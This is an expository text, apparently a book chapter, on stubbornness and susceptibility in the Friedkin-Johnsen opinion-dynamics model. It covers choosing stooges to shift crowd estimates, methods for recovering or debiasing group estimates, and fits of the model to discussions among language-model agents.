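Imagine four people at the corners of a square. They all guess 1,260 lb and are fully susceptible. Each divides their attention equally among their two neighbours and an outsider who never moves from 1,200 lb. If the organiser does nothing, all four end at 1,200 lb. Suppose the organiser can make two of them immovable. If these two are at opposite corners, each of the others has two immovable neighbours and settles at 1,240 lb. If they are side by side, each of the others has only one immovable neighbour and settles at 1,230 lb.

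The opposite corners do better because every side of the square touches one of them. In a larger network where everyone has the same number of neighbours, the organiser likewise gets the best result by choosing $k$ people who together touch every link, if such a group exists. Deciding whether it exists is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard. No fast method for it is known, and finding one would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

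Ristache and colleagues use this argument for their own measures. They add many isolated people who hold the outsider's opinion, which keeps the overall average near that opinion. Pulling the network's members away from that opinion then increases both the spread and the distance from the initial average.

Other limits and goals don't make the task easier. *On the Hardness of Opinion Dynamics Optimization with $L_1$-Budget on Varying Susceptibility* (2021) covers an organiser with a limit on the total change in stubbornness instead of the number of people. *Countering Election Sway* covers an organiser who wants to raise the median, which was Galton's preferred summary. It proves that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a result within any fixed factor of the best.

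### Choosing one person at a time

The greedy method is a common way to handle such problems. It picks the most useful person first, then the person who adds the most to that choice, and so on. It achieves at least 63 percent of the best possible result if adding someone never reduces the total and each person adds less when more people are already in the group.

Changing one person's stubbornness can have a larger effect after the organiser has changed someone else's, so returns need not diminish. In an example from the 2018 work, converted here to pounds, three people guess 1,300, 1,200 and 1,200 lb. Each has a stubbornness of 0.1 and listens equally to the other two. The organiser first makes the high guesser immovable. Making the third person almost fully susceptible then raises the average by 5.6 lb. If the organiser has already made the second person almost fully susceptible, the same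 change raises the average by 6.4 lb, because the second person no longer pulls the third back towards 1,200.

The difference can be much larger. Ristache and colleagues give an example, but it compares the gain from one person with the later gain from another, so it does not test whether the same person's contribution shrinks. Ann, Ben and Carol can be used to test this. Suppose all three are immovable, with Ann and Ben at 1,200 lb and Carol at 1,300 lb. Everyone in a very large crowd also guesses 1,200 lb. Half of them never move, and the other half are fully susceptible and listen only to Ann. If only Ann becomes susceptible, nothing changes, because Ben's guess is the same as hers. If only Ben does, he moves to 1,300 lb, but Ann and the crowd stay at 1,200 lb. If both do, half the crowd moves to 1,300 lb. A greedy organiser could easily miss this pair, since neither change achieves much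 alone.

Ristache and colleagues use the greedy method anyway, without a guarantee:

1. For each person who is not yet a stooge, calculate everyone's final opinions with that person immovable, and again with that person fully susceptible.
2. Keep the one change that raises (or lowers) the chosen measure most.
3. Repeat until there are $k$ stooges or no change helps.

For 50 stooges among 3,409 people, this would require about 340,000 calculations of the final opinions. To save time, the researchers store each person's gain from earlier rounds, test the most promising people first and stop when the rest look unlikely to do better. They also recalculate only the opinions that a change noticeably affects. On random networks of 150 people, the method did almost as well as checking every possible group.

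### Fifty stooges on Twitter

The main test uses a network of 3,409 Twitter users with 11,508 links. A link joins two users if one followed or mentioned the other. ChatGPT-3.5 scored 12,257 of their tweets from 0 to 10, once for support for Covid vaccination and once for support for Ukraine over Russia. The researchers rescaled these scores to run from 0 to 1 and used them as the users' initial opinions. They assigned stubbornness at random rather than measuring it, using ranges that rose with the number of tweets, from 0.4–0.6 for users with up to five tweets to 0.7–0.9 for those with more than 20. They then calculated the final opinions with the Friedkin-Johnsen model, so the test did not observe real changes of opinion.

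The table shows how much 50 stooges, about 1.5 percent of these users, could change two measures. Ristache and colleagues call the "error measure" the mean squared error. The last row covers 11 other Twitter networks of different sizes, in which every first opinion is 0 or 1 and everyone has a stubbornness of 0.5.

| Data | Error measure, largest rise | Error measure, largest cut | Squared spread, largest rise | Squared spread, largest cut |
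|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine war | 207.8% | 50.4% | 206.2% | 50.6% |
| Vaccination | 43.3% | 20.0% | 28.2% | 2.3% |
| 11 hashtag networks | 0.8–13.0% | 1.1–11.0% | 0.8–12.4% | 1.1–10.7% |

The abstract reports a 50.62 percent cut in the error measure for the war data, but the detailed results give this figure for the spread. The war data are also exceptional, because in the hashtag networks 50 stooges never changed either measure by more than 13 percent.

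On the vaccination data, the greedy method beat picking stooges at random or by their position in the network. Choosing the most connected or most central users worked well only for the first few stooges. In a simulated network with one large community and ten small ones, the stooges who raised the error measure and those who cut it were mostly the same people, but in a star-shaped network the two groups had almost no overlap.

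Making people more stubborn can bring opinions together as well as drive them apart. Shirzadi and colleagues report that making a neutral person more stubborn can reduce a combined index of polarization and disagreement.

The organiser also needs to know everyone's first opinion, and a language model's scores for those opinions may be wrong. *Robust Opinion Maximization* (Theologis, Terzi and colleagues, 2026) studies an organiser who wants to raise the average but may have overestimated some people's opinions. Giving all the power to the person with the highest score is risky in this case. Under one of the paper's models of error, the best plan either relies on a single person whose score is dependable or divides power among several high scorers so that each contributes equally to the average. In simulations with worst-case errors, organisers who trusted the scores completely sometimes did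 worse than if they had left the network alone.

### Spread counted as error

The error measure is the average squared distance between people's final opinions and the average of their first opinions, not the error of the crowd's average. By the same arithmetic as the diversity prediction theorem, it equals the squared shift of the group's average, which Ristache and colleagues call squared bias, plus the squared spread of the final opinions.

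Galton's crowd shows how much the spread alone can change this measure. Suppose the 787 people again have equal weights and a stubbornness of 0.5, except that the 25 highest and 25 lowest guessers are now immovable. The two groups balance, so the final average is still exactly right. But the error measure rises by 98 percent, because these 50 people stay at their extreme first guesses instead of moving halfway to the average.

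The war data are probably similar, since the percentages for the error measure and the spread are nearly equal. For the vaccination data, Ristache and colleagues plot the two parts and report that the bias stays low throughout, but this is hard to reconcile with their other results. If the bias were negligible, the stooges who cut the error measure by 20 percent would also have cut the squared spread by about 20 percent. Yet when they used the greedy method to reduce the spread directly, they achieved a reduction of only 2.3 percent. Either the method missed much better stooges, or the shift in the average mattered. Both measures also started small in these data, so a large percentage change may mean only a small change in people's opinions.

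The error measure also uses the initial average as its standard of accuracy, assuming that this average is an unbiased estimate of the true value. By this standard, no choice of stooges could make a crowd wiser than the average of its first guesses. If the first guesses share a bias, lowering the measure can make people less accurate. In the first example with Ann, Ben and Carol, the highest error that Ben's susceptibility can produce occurs when all three agree on 1,300 lb, but they would all be exactly right if the ox weighed that much.

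The Twitter data can't show whether stooges make a crowd more or less accurate, because they record attitudes, such as support for Ukraine or for vaccination, and there is no true value to compare an attitude with.

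## Recovering or improving the group's estimate

An organiser can deal with uneven stubbornness in several ways, depending on what they know. Some methods restore the average of the first guesses. Others try to improve on that average by giving more weight to people who are more accurate or whose biases cancel each other out.

### Collecting guesses before the discussion

The easiest remedy is to collect private guesses before anyone talks and average them. In the ten-person group with one immovable member, this gives 1,198 lb, the ox's exact weight, instead of the 1,232 lb the group settles on after discussion.

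This average still contains any bias that the first guesses share. An organiser who has measured the bias on similar questions can correct for it. For example, if the logarithm of the median guess is usually 0.9 times the logarithm of the truth, the organiser can divide the logarithm of a median of 4,000 by 0.9. The result is the logarithm of about 10,000, which is the corrected estimate. In *Counteracting estimation bias and social influence to improve the wisdom of crowds*, Kao and colleagues apply such corrections to guesses about the number of objects and find that a corrected mean stays accurate whether or not people have seen each other's estimates.

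Ignoring the discussion also discards anything people learn from it, such as the demonstrably right answer that spread through most of Friedkin and colleagues' groups. In an experiment on a large live crowd, reported in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (2017), averaging small groups' consensus decisions was substantially more accurate than averaging people's initial independent opinions.

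Small groups also limit the damage one stubborn person can do. If nobody listens to anyone outside their group, each group's combined power equals its share of the crowd. In a crowd of 780 people split into groups of ten, an immovable person can't have more than 1.3 percent of the power, even if everyone else in their group is fully susceptible. An organiser can therefore record private guesses, let small groups debate, and keep the averages from before and after the debate. The organiser can then use past questions with known answers to judge which average to trust.

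### Working backwards from final opinions

An organiser who arrives after the discussion can still recover the first guesses if they know the influence matrix and everyone's susceptibility. Let $s_i$ now be the weighted average of the final opinions that person $i$ hears. A settled opinion satisfies $y_i(\infty) = a_i s_i + (1-a_i)\,y_i(0)$, so

$$y_i(0) = \frac{y_i(\infty)-a_i s_i}{1-a_i} = y_i(\infty) + \frac{a_i}{1-a_i}\big(y_i(\infty)-s_i\big)$$

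For the whole group at once, this is

$$y(0) = (I-A)^{-1}(I-AW)\,y(\infty)$$

The calculation recovers each person's first guess by moving their final opinion further from what they heard, by a multiple of the gap between the two. In the ten-person group, the nine movable people end at 1,227.9 lb on average, 4.2 lb below the group's average of 1,232.1 lb. Their susceptibility is 0.9, so the multiple is 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9. Moving their average down by another 37.9 lb returns it to 1,190 lb, the average of their first guesses.

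The same multiplication applies to errors in the data. When a person with a susceptibility of 0.9 has no self-weight, a 1 lb error in their recorded final opinion becomes a 10 lb error in their recovered first guess. If people report their final opinions with independent random errors of 5 lb, each movable person's recovered guess in the ten-person group has an error of about 47 lb.

The recovered average is much more precise than the individual recovered guesses, because their inflated errors largely cancel. Its random error is 4.6 lb, well below the 34 lb shift it corrects. An organiser who cares only about the group's average can therefore use this method even when the individual guesses it recovers are nearly useless.

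A wrong susceptibility does more harm, since it pushes all nine people in the same direction:

| Susceptibility the organiser assumes for the nine | Their recovered average (lb) | Recovered group average (lb) | Error (lb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,204 | 1,211 | +13 |
| 0.90 (correct) | 1,190 | 1,198 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 1,148 | 1,160 | −38 |

If the organiser overestimates susceptibility by 0.05, the corrected group estimate is slightly worse than the uncorrected one. When susceptibility is high but the organiser is unsure of its exact value, it is safer to assume a lower value and correct too little.

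If someone is fully susceptible, the formula divides by zero. Person 3 in the earlier three-person example is fully susceptible, so their first guess has no effect on the final opinions. The organiser can recover the other two guesses, 1,300 and 1,200 lb, but not the group's original average.

Stopping early can save the missing guess. After two rounds, person 3's opinion is

$$y_3(2) = 0.625\,y_1(0) + 0.25\,y_2(0) + 0.125\,y_3(0)$$

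Person 3 holds 1,250 lb at that point, which gives the correct first guess of 1,100 lb. But because the weight is 0.125, an error of 1 lb in this opinion becomes an error of 8 lb in the recovered guess.

In a large network, the organiser doesn't need to recover everyone's guess, because each calculation uses only one person's final opinion and those of the people they listen to. *Sublinear-Time Opinion Estimation in the Friedkin--Johnsen Model* (2024) gives a method that samples people at random and estimates their first opinions. With a probability the user chooses, every estimate in the sample falls within a set margin of error. The running time grows with the sample size and the average number of ties per person, not with the size of the network.

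### When the parameters are uncertain

The organiser can't work out people's susceptibilities from their final opinions alone, because for any values below 1, some set of first guesses would have led to exactly those opinions. A record of how opinions changed is also needed. *Estimating True Beliefs in Opinion Dynamics with Social Pressure* (2023) studies a related problem, in which people have fixed beliefs but may declare something else under pressure. Its method finds the beliefs and levels of resistance that make the whole history of declarations most likely. As the history grows, the estimates converge to the correct values in any connected network with mutual ties, even if the declarations approach consensus. This doesn't guarantee accurate estimates for a group that has revised its guesses only three times.

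A person's susceptibility may also depend on the answers they see. Das, Gollapudi and Munagala, in *Modeling Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, had about 200 people answer each of two online surveys about the number of dots in a picture or the sales of cars and soft drinks. The researchers then showed each person 5, 10 or 20 invented answers, all higher or all lower than that person's own. Some people kept their answers, some compromised, and others adopted one of the answers they saw, preferring those near their own. The same person could respond differently when the number or spread of the other answers changed. A susceptibility measured by showing people five answers may therefore be wrong when they see twenty.

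Jayles and colleagues found that people gave more weight to estimates higher than their own than to lower ones. An organiser who tries to recover the original guesses using one susceptibility for both directions will therefore correct some too much and others too little.

Inversion also assumes that people respond to an average. As its title suggests, *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions* models people who follow the most common opinion instead. If someone hears guesses of 1,200, 1,200 and 1,500 lb, the average is 1,300 lb but the most common guess is 1,200 lb. With a susceptibility of 0.5, using the wrong one changes the recovered guess by 100 lb.

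### Relying on people who resist

An organiser can rely more on people who changed their opinions little, instead of undoing everyone's change. In *Debiasing social wisdom*, Das, Gollapudi and colleagues (2013) use a model of opinion formation to estimate each person's tendency to conform, then use these estimates to decide whose opinions to sample. They tested the method on online experiments with people and on simulated data. They aim to recover what the crowd would have estimated without social influence, so even a perfect result keeps any bias in the first guesses.

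Sampling only stubborn people can also bias the estimate if their first guesses differ from everyone else's. If the stubborn half of a crowd first guessed 1,200 lb on average and the yielding half guessed 1,100 lb, the crowd's original average was 1,150 lb, but a sample of stubborn people would give about 1,200 lb however large it was. The organiser has to correct for this difference or have reason to think that stubbornness is unrelated to first guesses.

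Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, hope for exactly such a relationship. They assume that people resist because they know more, and they try to beat the crowd's original average instead of recovering it. Their method needs each person's answers before and after seeing other people's, but no record of past accuracy:

1. Calculate each person's susceptibility from the logarithms of their two answers.
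2. Remove people one at a time, starting with those whose susceptibility is furthest from zero, and calculate the geometric mean of the remaining first guesses.
3. Compare this mean with those of 100,000 random subgroups of the same size, and keep the cutoffs at which the difference is statistically significant.
4. Average the results over these cutoffs, giving more weight to the more significant ones.

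Madirolas and de Polavieja applied this to Lorenz and colleagues' Zurich data. For the length of the Swiss-Italian border, the significant cutoffs ranged from 0.06 to 0.45.

| Question | True value | Whole crowd | Resistant people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of Swiss-Italian border (km) | 734 | 302 | 714 |
| Rapes in Switzerland, 2006 | 639 | 257 | 624 |
| Assaults in Switzerland, 2006 | 9,272 | 3,685 | 6,170 |
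| Population density of Switzerland | 184 | 115 | no significant subgroup |

For assaults, the paper's text gives 6,654 instead of 6,170, but both are much closer to the true value than the crowd's estimate. A second method, which looks for clusters of resistant people with similar guesses, gave 171 to 177 for population density. Neither method found a usable subgroup for the questions about murders and new immigrants.

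Madirolas and de Polavieja suggest that people worked out their answers in different ways. The straight-line distance between the ends of the Swiss-Italian border is 288 km, and the guesses of the people who yielded most clustered around 216 km. Those who pictured the border's winding shape would have guessed higher and had good reason to ignore low numbers. A model in which everyone's guesses were centred on the truth, but some were noisier than others, predicted the data very poorly, so the resistant people seem to have had less bias as well as less noise.

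These gains are impressive, but they all come from one experiment in which the crowd guessed too low on every question, so any rule that selected higher guesses would have helped. Some people may also have looked resistant because they already agreed with the number they saw. In one condition that number was the arithmetic mean, which was well above the typical guess, so people near it would have had high guesses and little reason to move. A convincing test would need new questions, including some on which the crowd guesses too high.

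People can also resist because they are obstinate. In the ten-person group, the only person who resists is the one who guessed 1,270 lb. Relying on that person replaces an exact estimate with one that is 72 lb too high, twice the error that the discussion caused. The organiser cannot tell this person from an expert using a single set of answers, and needs earlier questions with known answers to check whether people who resisted were also closer to the truth.

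Declared confidence is easier to collect than a measure of resistance, but it was a poor substitute in the Zurich data. It explained only 3 percent of the variation in susceptibility, and selecting confident people did not improve the estimates. Resistance was also not a stable trait. Among the four questions in the table, only the border and rape questions had significantly more resistant people in common than chance would produce, so an organiser would have to measure resistance again for each question.

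Selecting people also makes the average noisier. The resistant group was about a quarter of the crowd, and averaging a quarter as many independent guesses doubles the random error. For an unbiased crowd the size of Galton's, that would raise the typical error from 2.2 to 4.4 lb.

### Letting people choose whom to follow

If a group answers many questions and learns the results, its members can find out whom to trust. Almaatouq, Noriega Campero and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Wisdom of the Network*, with two online experiments of 719 and 702 people. Groups of 12 estimated the correlation in 20 scatter plots. Everyone's plot had the same true correlation, but some people saw clear plots and others saw ones with few points or misleading outliers. Nobody knew how good their own plot was. After ten rounds, the researchers reshuffled who got the clear plots.

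In each round, people made a private guess, saw the answers of the people they followed, and could then revise their guess. Some groups had a fixed random network, while in other groups each person could choose up to three people to follow in the next round. The researchers also varied whether people saw no scores, only their own, or everyone's. The table shows how much each change reduced the error of the group's average, both over all rounds and in the second half of each ten-round block, after people had time to adapt.

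| Change | All rounds | After adapting |
|---|---|---|
| From a fixed network to a free choice of whom to follow, with everyone's scores visible | 18% | 40% |
| From no scores to one's own score, with free choice | 11% (not significant) | 29% |
| From one's own score to everyone's, with free choice | 16% | 29% |

The networks became centred on the best performers. But if everyone had copied the best person, the group could not have done better than that person. Once a group with free choice and full scores had adapted, its average estimate had 21 percent less error than that of the best individual among people working alone.

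Almaatouq and colleagues attribute the rest of the gain to stubbornness. People whose first guesses were more accurate gave less weight to others' answers, and this link grew stronger when people saw their own scores. Feedback therefore improved both the influence matrix and the susceptibilities. This also explains how people could improve when they saw only their own scores.

Their measure of resistance is flawed because it ignores the direction of a revision. Someone who moves 40 percent of the way towards the others gets the same score as someone who moves equally far away from them. If accurate people moved away more often, the measure would understate their resistance.

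This remedy needs repeated tasks whose answers arrive quickly, so it can't help a crowd that meets once to guess the weight of an ox. In the researchers' simulations, adding noise to the scores gradually removed the advantage over independent guesses. Networks that adapted quickly did better when conditions changed often, while slower ones eventually reached lower errors in stable conditions.

### Setting susceptibilities to reduce bias

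An organiser who has measured people's biases could choose their susceptibilities directly. Tian, Sheng and colleagues keep the influence matrix fixed and look for susceptibilities that minimize the squared collective bias of the final average, $\big(\sum_i x_i\delta_i\big)^2$, where $x_i$ is person $i$'s power and $\delta_i$ is their bias. Adjusting susceptibilities one at a time is hard because each one affects everyone's power in a complicated way. But the collective bias depends on susceptibilities only through the powers, so they first find the best powers and then find susceptibilities that produce them.

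The best distribution of power depends on whether people's biases have the same sign. If everyone overestimates, no weighted average can have less bias than the least biased person, so that person should have all the power. The organiser can arrange this by making everyone else fully susceptible and leaving the least biased person at least partly stubborn, as long as everyone listens to that person, directly or through others. The organiser needs to know that everyone overestimates and whose guesses are lowest on average, but not the true value.

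If the organiser can't make people fully susceptible, the more biased people keep some power. Tian and colleagues give the best plan for the case where each of these people listens, on average, to people less biased than themselves. The organiser should make the more biased people as susceptible as possible, and should make a least biased person immovable if that person listens directly to anyone more biased.

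When some people guess too high and others too low, their biases can cancel completely. For two people with biases of +30 and −10 lb, powers of 1/4 and 3/4 give $\frac14\times 30 - \frac34\times 10 = 0$. In a larger group, the organiser pairs each person with someone of opposite bias. Everyone starts with $1/n$ of the power and splits it with their partner in the proportions that cancel the pair's biases. Several people can share a partner, so the numbers of high and low guessers can differ. Every pair has zero bias, so the whole group does too, and everyone keeps some power.

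### Finding susceptibilities that give the right powers

The second stage uses the flow of power described earlier. Let $\gamma_i$ be the total power that person $i$ passes on. What a person keeps and passes on must equal what they receive:

$$x_i + \gamma_i = \frac1n + \sum_j w_{ji}\,\gamma_j, \qquad a_i = \frac{\gamma_i}{x_i+\gamma_i}$$

The organiser chooses the powers $x_i$, solves the first equation for the flows $\gamma_i$, and reads off the susceptibilities from the second.

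Suppose the two people with biases of +30 and −10 lb listen only to each other. The first equation becomes $\gamma_1 = \gamma_2 + \frac14$. The smallest solution has $\gamma_2=0$ and $\gamma_1=\frac14$, which gives susceptibilities of 0.5 and 0. The second person never moves, the first moves halfway toward the second, and the average has no bias.

A solution to the first equation sometimes contains negative flows, which are impossible. If the network is strongly connected, meaning that everyone can influence everyone else directly or through others, the organiser can fix this by adding a circulation, in which each person passes on as much extra power as they receive. The circulation leaves the powers $x_i$ unchanged and can be large enough to make every flow positive. A strongly connected network can therefore produce any allocation of power.

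Other networks can't, such as those in which a subgroup listens to nobody outside it. The subgroup can gain power from outsiders but can't lose any to them, so its share of the power is always at least its share of the crowd. If three people in a five-person network form a closed subgroup, together they have at least 60 percent of the power, whatever their susceptibilities.

Adding circulation also makes people more susceptible, so a group of very open-minded people can have the same final powers as a group divided into stubborn and yielding members. For the same two people, susceptibilities of 0.91 and 0.75 give powers of 1/4 and 3/4, just as 0.5 and 0 do. But the more open-minded group takes longer to settle. The bias of its average is still 6.8 lb after two rounds, whereas with susceptibilities of 0.5 and 0 the bias falls from 10 lb to zero in one round. For real discussions, the organiser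 should therefore prefer the solution with less circulation.

### The five-agent example

Tian and colleagues demonstrate the method on a strongly connected network of five agents with biases of −2, 5, 3, −6 and 1. They pair the first agent with the second, the third with the fourth, and the fifth with the first.

| Agent | Bias | Power | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.11 | 0.59 |
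| 3 | 3 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| 4 | −6 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.64 |

The fifth agent has the smallest bias and is also the most susceptible. When biases have mixed signs, an agent's power depends on which other agents' biases it can offset as well as on its own accuracy.

With these susceptibilities, the collective bias falls to zero, compared with 0.32 when every agent has a susceptibility of 0.5. The improvement over the plain average of the first guesses is smaller, because that average has a bias of only 0.2.

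In a second network, the first three agents form one closed subgroup and the last two form another, so the subgroups' combined powers are always 0.6 and 0.4. In the table, the first three agents' powers add up to 0.73, which this network can't produce. A different pairing gives powers of 21/95, 18/95, 18/95, 20/95 and 18/95. These also cancel the biases, and the first three add up to 0.6.

### The price of removing bias

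Removing bias can make the estimate less accurate by increasing its random error. If the two people with biases of +30 and −10 lb have equal variances $\sigma^2$, the plain average has an expected squared error of $10^2+0.5\sigma^2$. Cancelling the biases gives $0.625\sigma^2$, which is lower only if the standard deviation is below about 28 lb. If the standard deviation is 60 lb, cancelling the biases raises the typical error from 44 to 47 lb.

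The increase in error can be larger when all the biases have the same sign. If three people have biases of 10, 20 and 40 lb and standard deviations of 60 lb, their plain average is typically 42 lb off. Giving all the power to the least biased person raises the typical error to 61 lb. If their standard deviations were 10 lb, the same change would reduce the typical error from 24 to 14 lb.

Tian and colleagues argue for reducing bias first, because a precise estimate of the wrong value is still poor. They then suggest choosing the allocation with the least variance among those with the least bias. In the five-agent example, if all the agents have the same variance, the powers in the table make the average's variance 22 percent higher than the plain average's. Powers of about 0.21, 0.19, 0.19, 0.22 and 0.20 also remove the bias, but raise the variance by only 0.3 percent. Someone who wants the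 smallest expected squared error can minimize it directly with the same two-stage method.

### What the organiser must know about the biases

Cancelling mixed biases requires knowing their relative sizes but not their scale. If a harder question doubles biases of +30 and −10 lb to +60 and −20, powers of 1/4 and 3/4 still cancel them. Subtracting the old biases from the new guesses would instead leave errors of +30 and −10 lb. Tian and colleagues therefore propose measuring biases on questions with known answers and using the same susceptibilities for other questions of the same kind.

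If the measured biases $\hat\delta_i$ are slightly wrong, the resulting powers $\hat x_i$ leave a limited bias:

$$\Big|\sum_i \hat x_i\,\delta_i\Big| \;\le\; \min_c\,\max_i\,\big|\delta_i - c\,\hat\delta_i\big|$$

The right-hand side is the largest discrepancy left after multiplying all the measured biases by the number $c$ that makes them fit the real ones best. If the measured biases are +30 and −10 lb and the real ones are +36 and −8 lb, the best $c$ is 1.1 and the limit is 3 lb. The actual bias is also 3 lb, compared with 14 lb for the plain average.

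The method cannot protect against a new bias that everyone shares on the next question, perhaps because the ox looks unusually heavy, since no set of powers can remove a shared bias.

The examples in this work are all numerical, with no test on people. For sensors that share measurements, susceptibility is a setting in the software. Tian and colleagues suggest that the moderator of a Delphi panel could influence people's susceptibilities, and mention education and self-reflection as ways to change them. But these offer no obvious way to give one panellist a susceptibility of 0.59 and another 0.08. A moderator who has everyone's first guesses doesn't need to change susceptibilities, since they can calculate the average of those guesses weighted by the chosen powers.

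## Stubbornness in groups of language models

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. Developers increasingly have several copies of a model discuss a question and revise their answers. In 2026, several research teams fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen model to such discussions. Each copy, or agent, has its own instructions and sees some of the other agents' messages. Researchers can rerun these discussions as often as they like, which they can't do with people. All the discussions show how opinions move, but only those about questions with known answers, rather than matters of opinion, can also show whether the group becomes more accurate.

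### Turning messages into numbers

If a question has a fixed set of answers, researchers can ask each agent for a probability for every answer, such as 0.8 for one and 0.05 for each of the other four. The Friedkin-Johnsen rule then applies to each answer separately with the same weights. Because the weights sum to 1, each agent's new probabilities do too.

When agents write free text, another program has to score it. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a program that rates how positive or negative a message is. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar each post was to a statement and to the statement's opposite, and took the difference as the opinion. On 100 posts about climate change, these scores agreed only moderately with the researchers'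 own ratings, and they were noisier for sceptical posts.

Researchers then fit the model much as they do for people, using a computer to search for the susceptibilities and influence weights that predict each agent's next opinion with the smallest squared errors.

### Five identical agents

He and colleagues gave five copies of the same model different starting stances, from strongly positive to strongly negative, on the question "What kind of person is Noah?" Noah is fictional, so the model had little prior knowledge of him. The copies posted short messages for 20 rounds, and each copy's first message stayed in its prompt throughout.

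| Model | Average susceptibility | Average self-weight | Total fitting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| Mistral Large | 0.98 | 0.27 | 1.65 |

Every average susceptibility is above 0.8, so the agents kept little weight on their own first opinions. If five agents all had GPT-4o mini's average susceptibility and all used the same weights for the group's opinions, 18 percent of their initial disagreement would remain, compared with 2 percent at Mistral Large's average.

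The fitting errors are harder to interpret because they don't account for how much opinions moved. A group that agreed early and then stopped changing would have a small error under almost any averaging model. He and colleagues also fitted the DeGroot model to discussions whose prompts left out the first message, and its errors were smaller for all five language models. This doesn't make it the better model, because the Friedkin-Johnsen model includes DeGroot's as a special case and would have fitted the same conversations at least as well.

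In a mixed group with one agent of each kind, four of the five had a susceptibility of almost exactly 1. Mistral Large had the lowest, at 0.86, but it had been the most susceptible model in the identical groups, so a susceptibility measured in one group may not hold in another. He and colleagues describe Llama 3.3 as holding on to its negative stance in the mixed group, but its fitted susceptibility was 1 and its self-weight was 0.69. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, these values mean that it changed its opinion slowly but put no lasting weight on its initial one.

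### What a good fit measures

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) reports much closer fits. The researchers ran groups of four, six or eight agents for ten rounds, using six language models and two sets of 100 multiple-choice questions. Each group included one agent they had made stubborn. Depending on the language model and the questions, the Friedkin-Johnsen model explained 85 to 98 percent of the variation in the agents' probabilities. When the researchers fitted it to the first seven rounds and used it to predict the last three, it explained 77 to 97 percent.

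Few experiments on people have tested predictions of such late revisions. But these groups usually settled in fewer than ten rounds, so predicting no revisions after the seventh round might have been nearly as accurate.

A model can track the level of opinions closely but predict changes in them badly. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) had three agents diagnose a disease from its symptoms over five rounds. The agents formed a ring, in which each saw the previous answer of one other agent. Across 90 discussions with three language models, the Friedkin-Johnsen model explained 30 to 37 percent of the variation in opinion changes in the discussions it was fitted to, but only 4 to 12 percent in a new discussion of the same case. The two studies used different models and tasks, so measuring changes rather than levels may not account for the whole difference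 between their results.

### Drift that first opinions do not explain

In many of these diagnoses, the probability of the correct disease rose above the highest value any agent had given at the start. The Friedkin-Johnsen model cannot reproduce this, whatever the susceptibilities and weights, because its opinions always stay within the range of the initial opinions.

Pokharel and Dantu therefore give each agent a hidden anchor, $b_i$, which pulls on its opinion in every round:

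$$y_i(t+1) = y_i(t) + \alpha\sum_j \big(y_j(t)-y_i(t)\big) + \beta_i\big(b_i-y_i(t)\big)$$

The sum covers the agents that agent $i$ listens to, and $\alpha$ and $\beta_i$ are the strengths of the two pulls. If the anchor equals the agent's first opinion, this is the Friedkin-Johnsen model. Otherwise, the anchor can pull opinions outside their initial range.

Adding an anchor to an averaging model always improves its fit to the discussions used to fit it, because there are more numbers to adjust. For new discussions, the anchor helped with only one of the three language models. The share of variation explained rose from 4 to 44 percent with Llama-3.1-70B but fell from 10 to 8 percent with Qwen3-32B. With gpt-oss-20b, the anchor model predicted changes less accurately than simply using the average change. Pokharel and Dantu conclude that gpt-oss-20b groups follow ordinary averaging, but the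 averaging models explained only 12 to 13 percent of the variation in their changes.

Probine and colleagues found a more consistent drift in larger groups. They had 30 agents debate climate change, vaccines or gun control for about ten steps, using small versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. They added a bias term, $b$, which is the same for every agent in a group:

$$y_i(t+1) = \lambda_s\sum_j w_{ij}\,y_j(t) + \lambda_0\,y_i(0) + \lambda_b\,b$$

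The weights $\lambda_s$, $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda_b$ sum to 1. In new discussions, the bias term reduced the error in the predicted group average by 14 to 88 percent, depending on the language model and topic. The weight on first opinions, $\lambda_0$, never exceeded 0.04, while the weight on the bias, $\lambda_b$, was between 0.17 and 0.37. Without the bias term, the Friedkin-Johnsen model predicted almost exactly as well as DeGroot's.

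The values for Llama 3.1 on gun control show how far such a group can drift. The bias is 0.85 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a weight of 0.289, and first opinions have a weight of 0.038. Suppose every agent starts at −0.5. Under the ordinary Friedkin-Johnsen model, a unanimous group never moves. With the bias term, everyone is at −0.11 after one round and eventually settles at

$$\frac{\lambda_0\,y(0)+\lambda_b\,b}{\lambda_0+\lambda_b} = \frac{0.038\times(-0.5)+0.289\times 0.85}{0.038+0.289} \approx 0.69$$

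The agents' first opinions together have 12 percent of the weight in the result, and the bias has the other 88 percent. The bias acts like a fixed outside source that influences every agent, as the mass media do in Taylor's early model. Final opinions can then lie anywhere between the lowest and highest values among the first opinions and $b$.

It is unclear what the bias represents. Training may have given the language model a standing view on the topic, but the prompts or the scoring could also make opinions appear to drift. For example, Probine and colleagues measure an agent's opinion by scoring its instructions until it first posts, and its posts after that. If the scoring program rates instructions and posts differently even when they express the same stance, opinions will appear to move when the agents start posting.

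Much of the drift may also have little to do with social influence. In the gun-control example, other agents' opinions had a weight of only 0.004. Versions of the model with a bias but no social influence often predicted the discussions as well as the full version. Fitting an averaging model to a discussion can make it look as though agents persuaded one another, even if they would have changed their opinions anyway.

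Language models' opinions can also change more suddenly than the Friedkin-Johnsen model predicts. *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025) compares the model with a debate between AI agents on nuclear energy, in which two political groups shifted sharply towards neutrality instead of adjusting gradually.

### Setting stubbornness and recovering it

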